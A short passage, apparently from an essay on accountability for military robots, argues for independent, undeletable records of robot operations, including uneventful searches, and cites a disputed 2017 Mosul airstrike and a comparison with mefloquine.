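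The grenade may destroy the robot, so the robot should send out a copy of its most important data while it still has a signal. Someone outside the army should also hold the records, since the army may be at fault. Heller expects digital trails to help expose anyone who deliberately programs a machine to commit a crime, but they will not help if the army can delete or withhold them.

Investigators still have to visit the house and talk to survivors. The Pentagon and the survivors of the March 2017 airstrike in Mosul disagreed about whether explosives were stored in the building, and the aircraft's records would be unlikely to settle that. Armies should also keep the data from searches in which nobody died. As with mefloquine, it takes a large number of cases to learn how often the robot misses people, and records of disasters alone are not enough.
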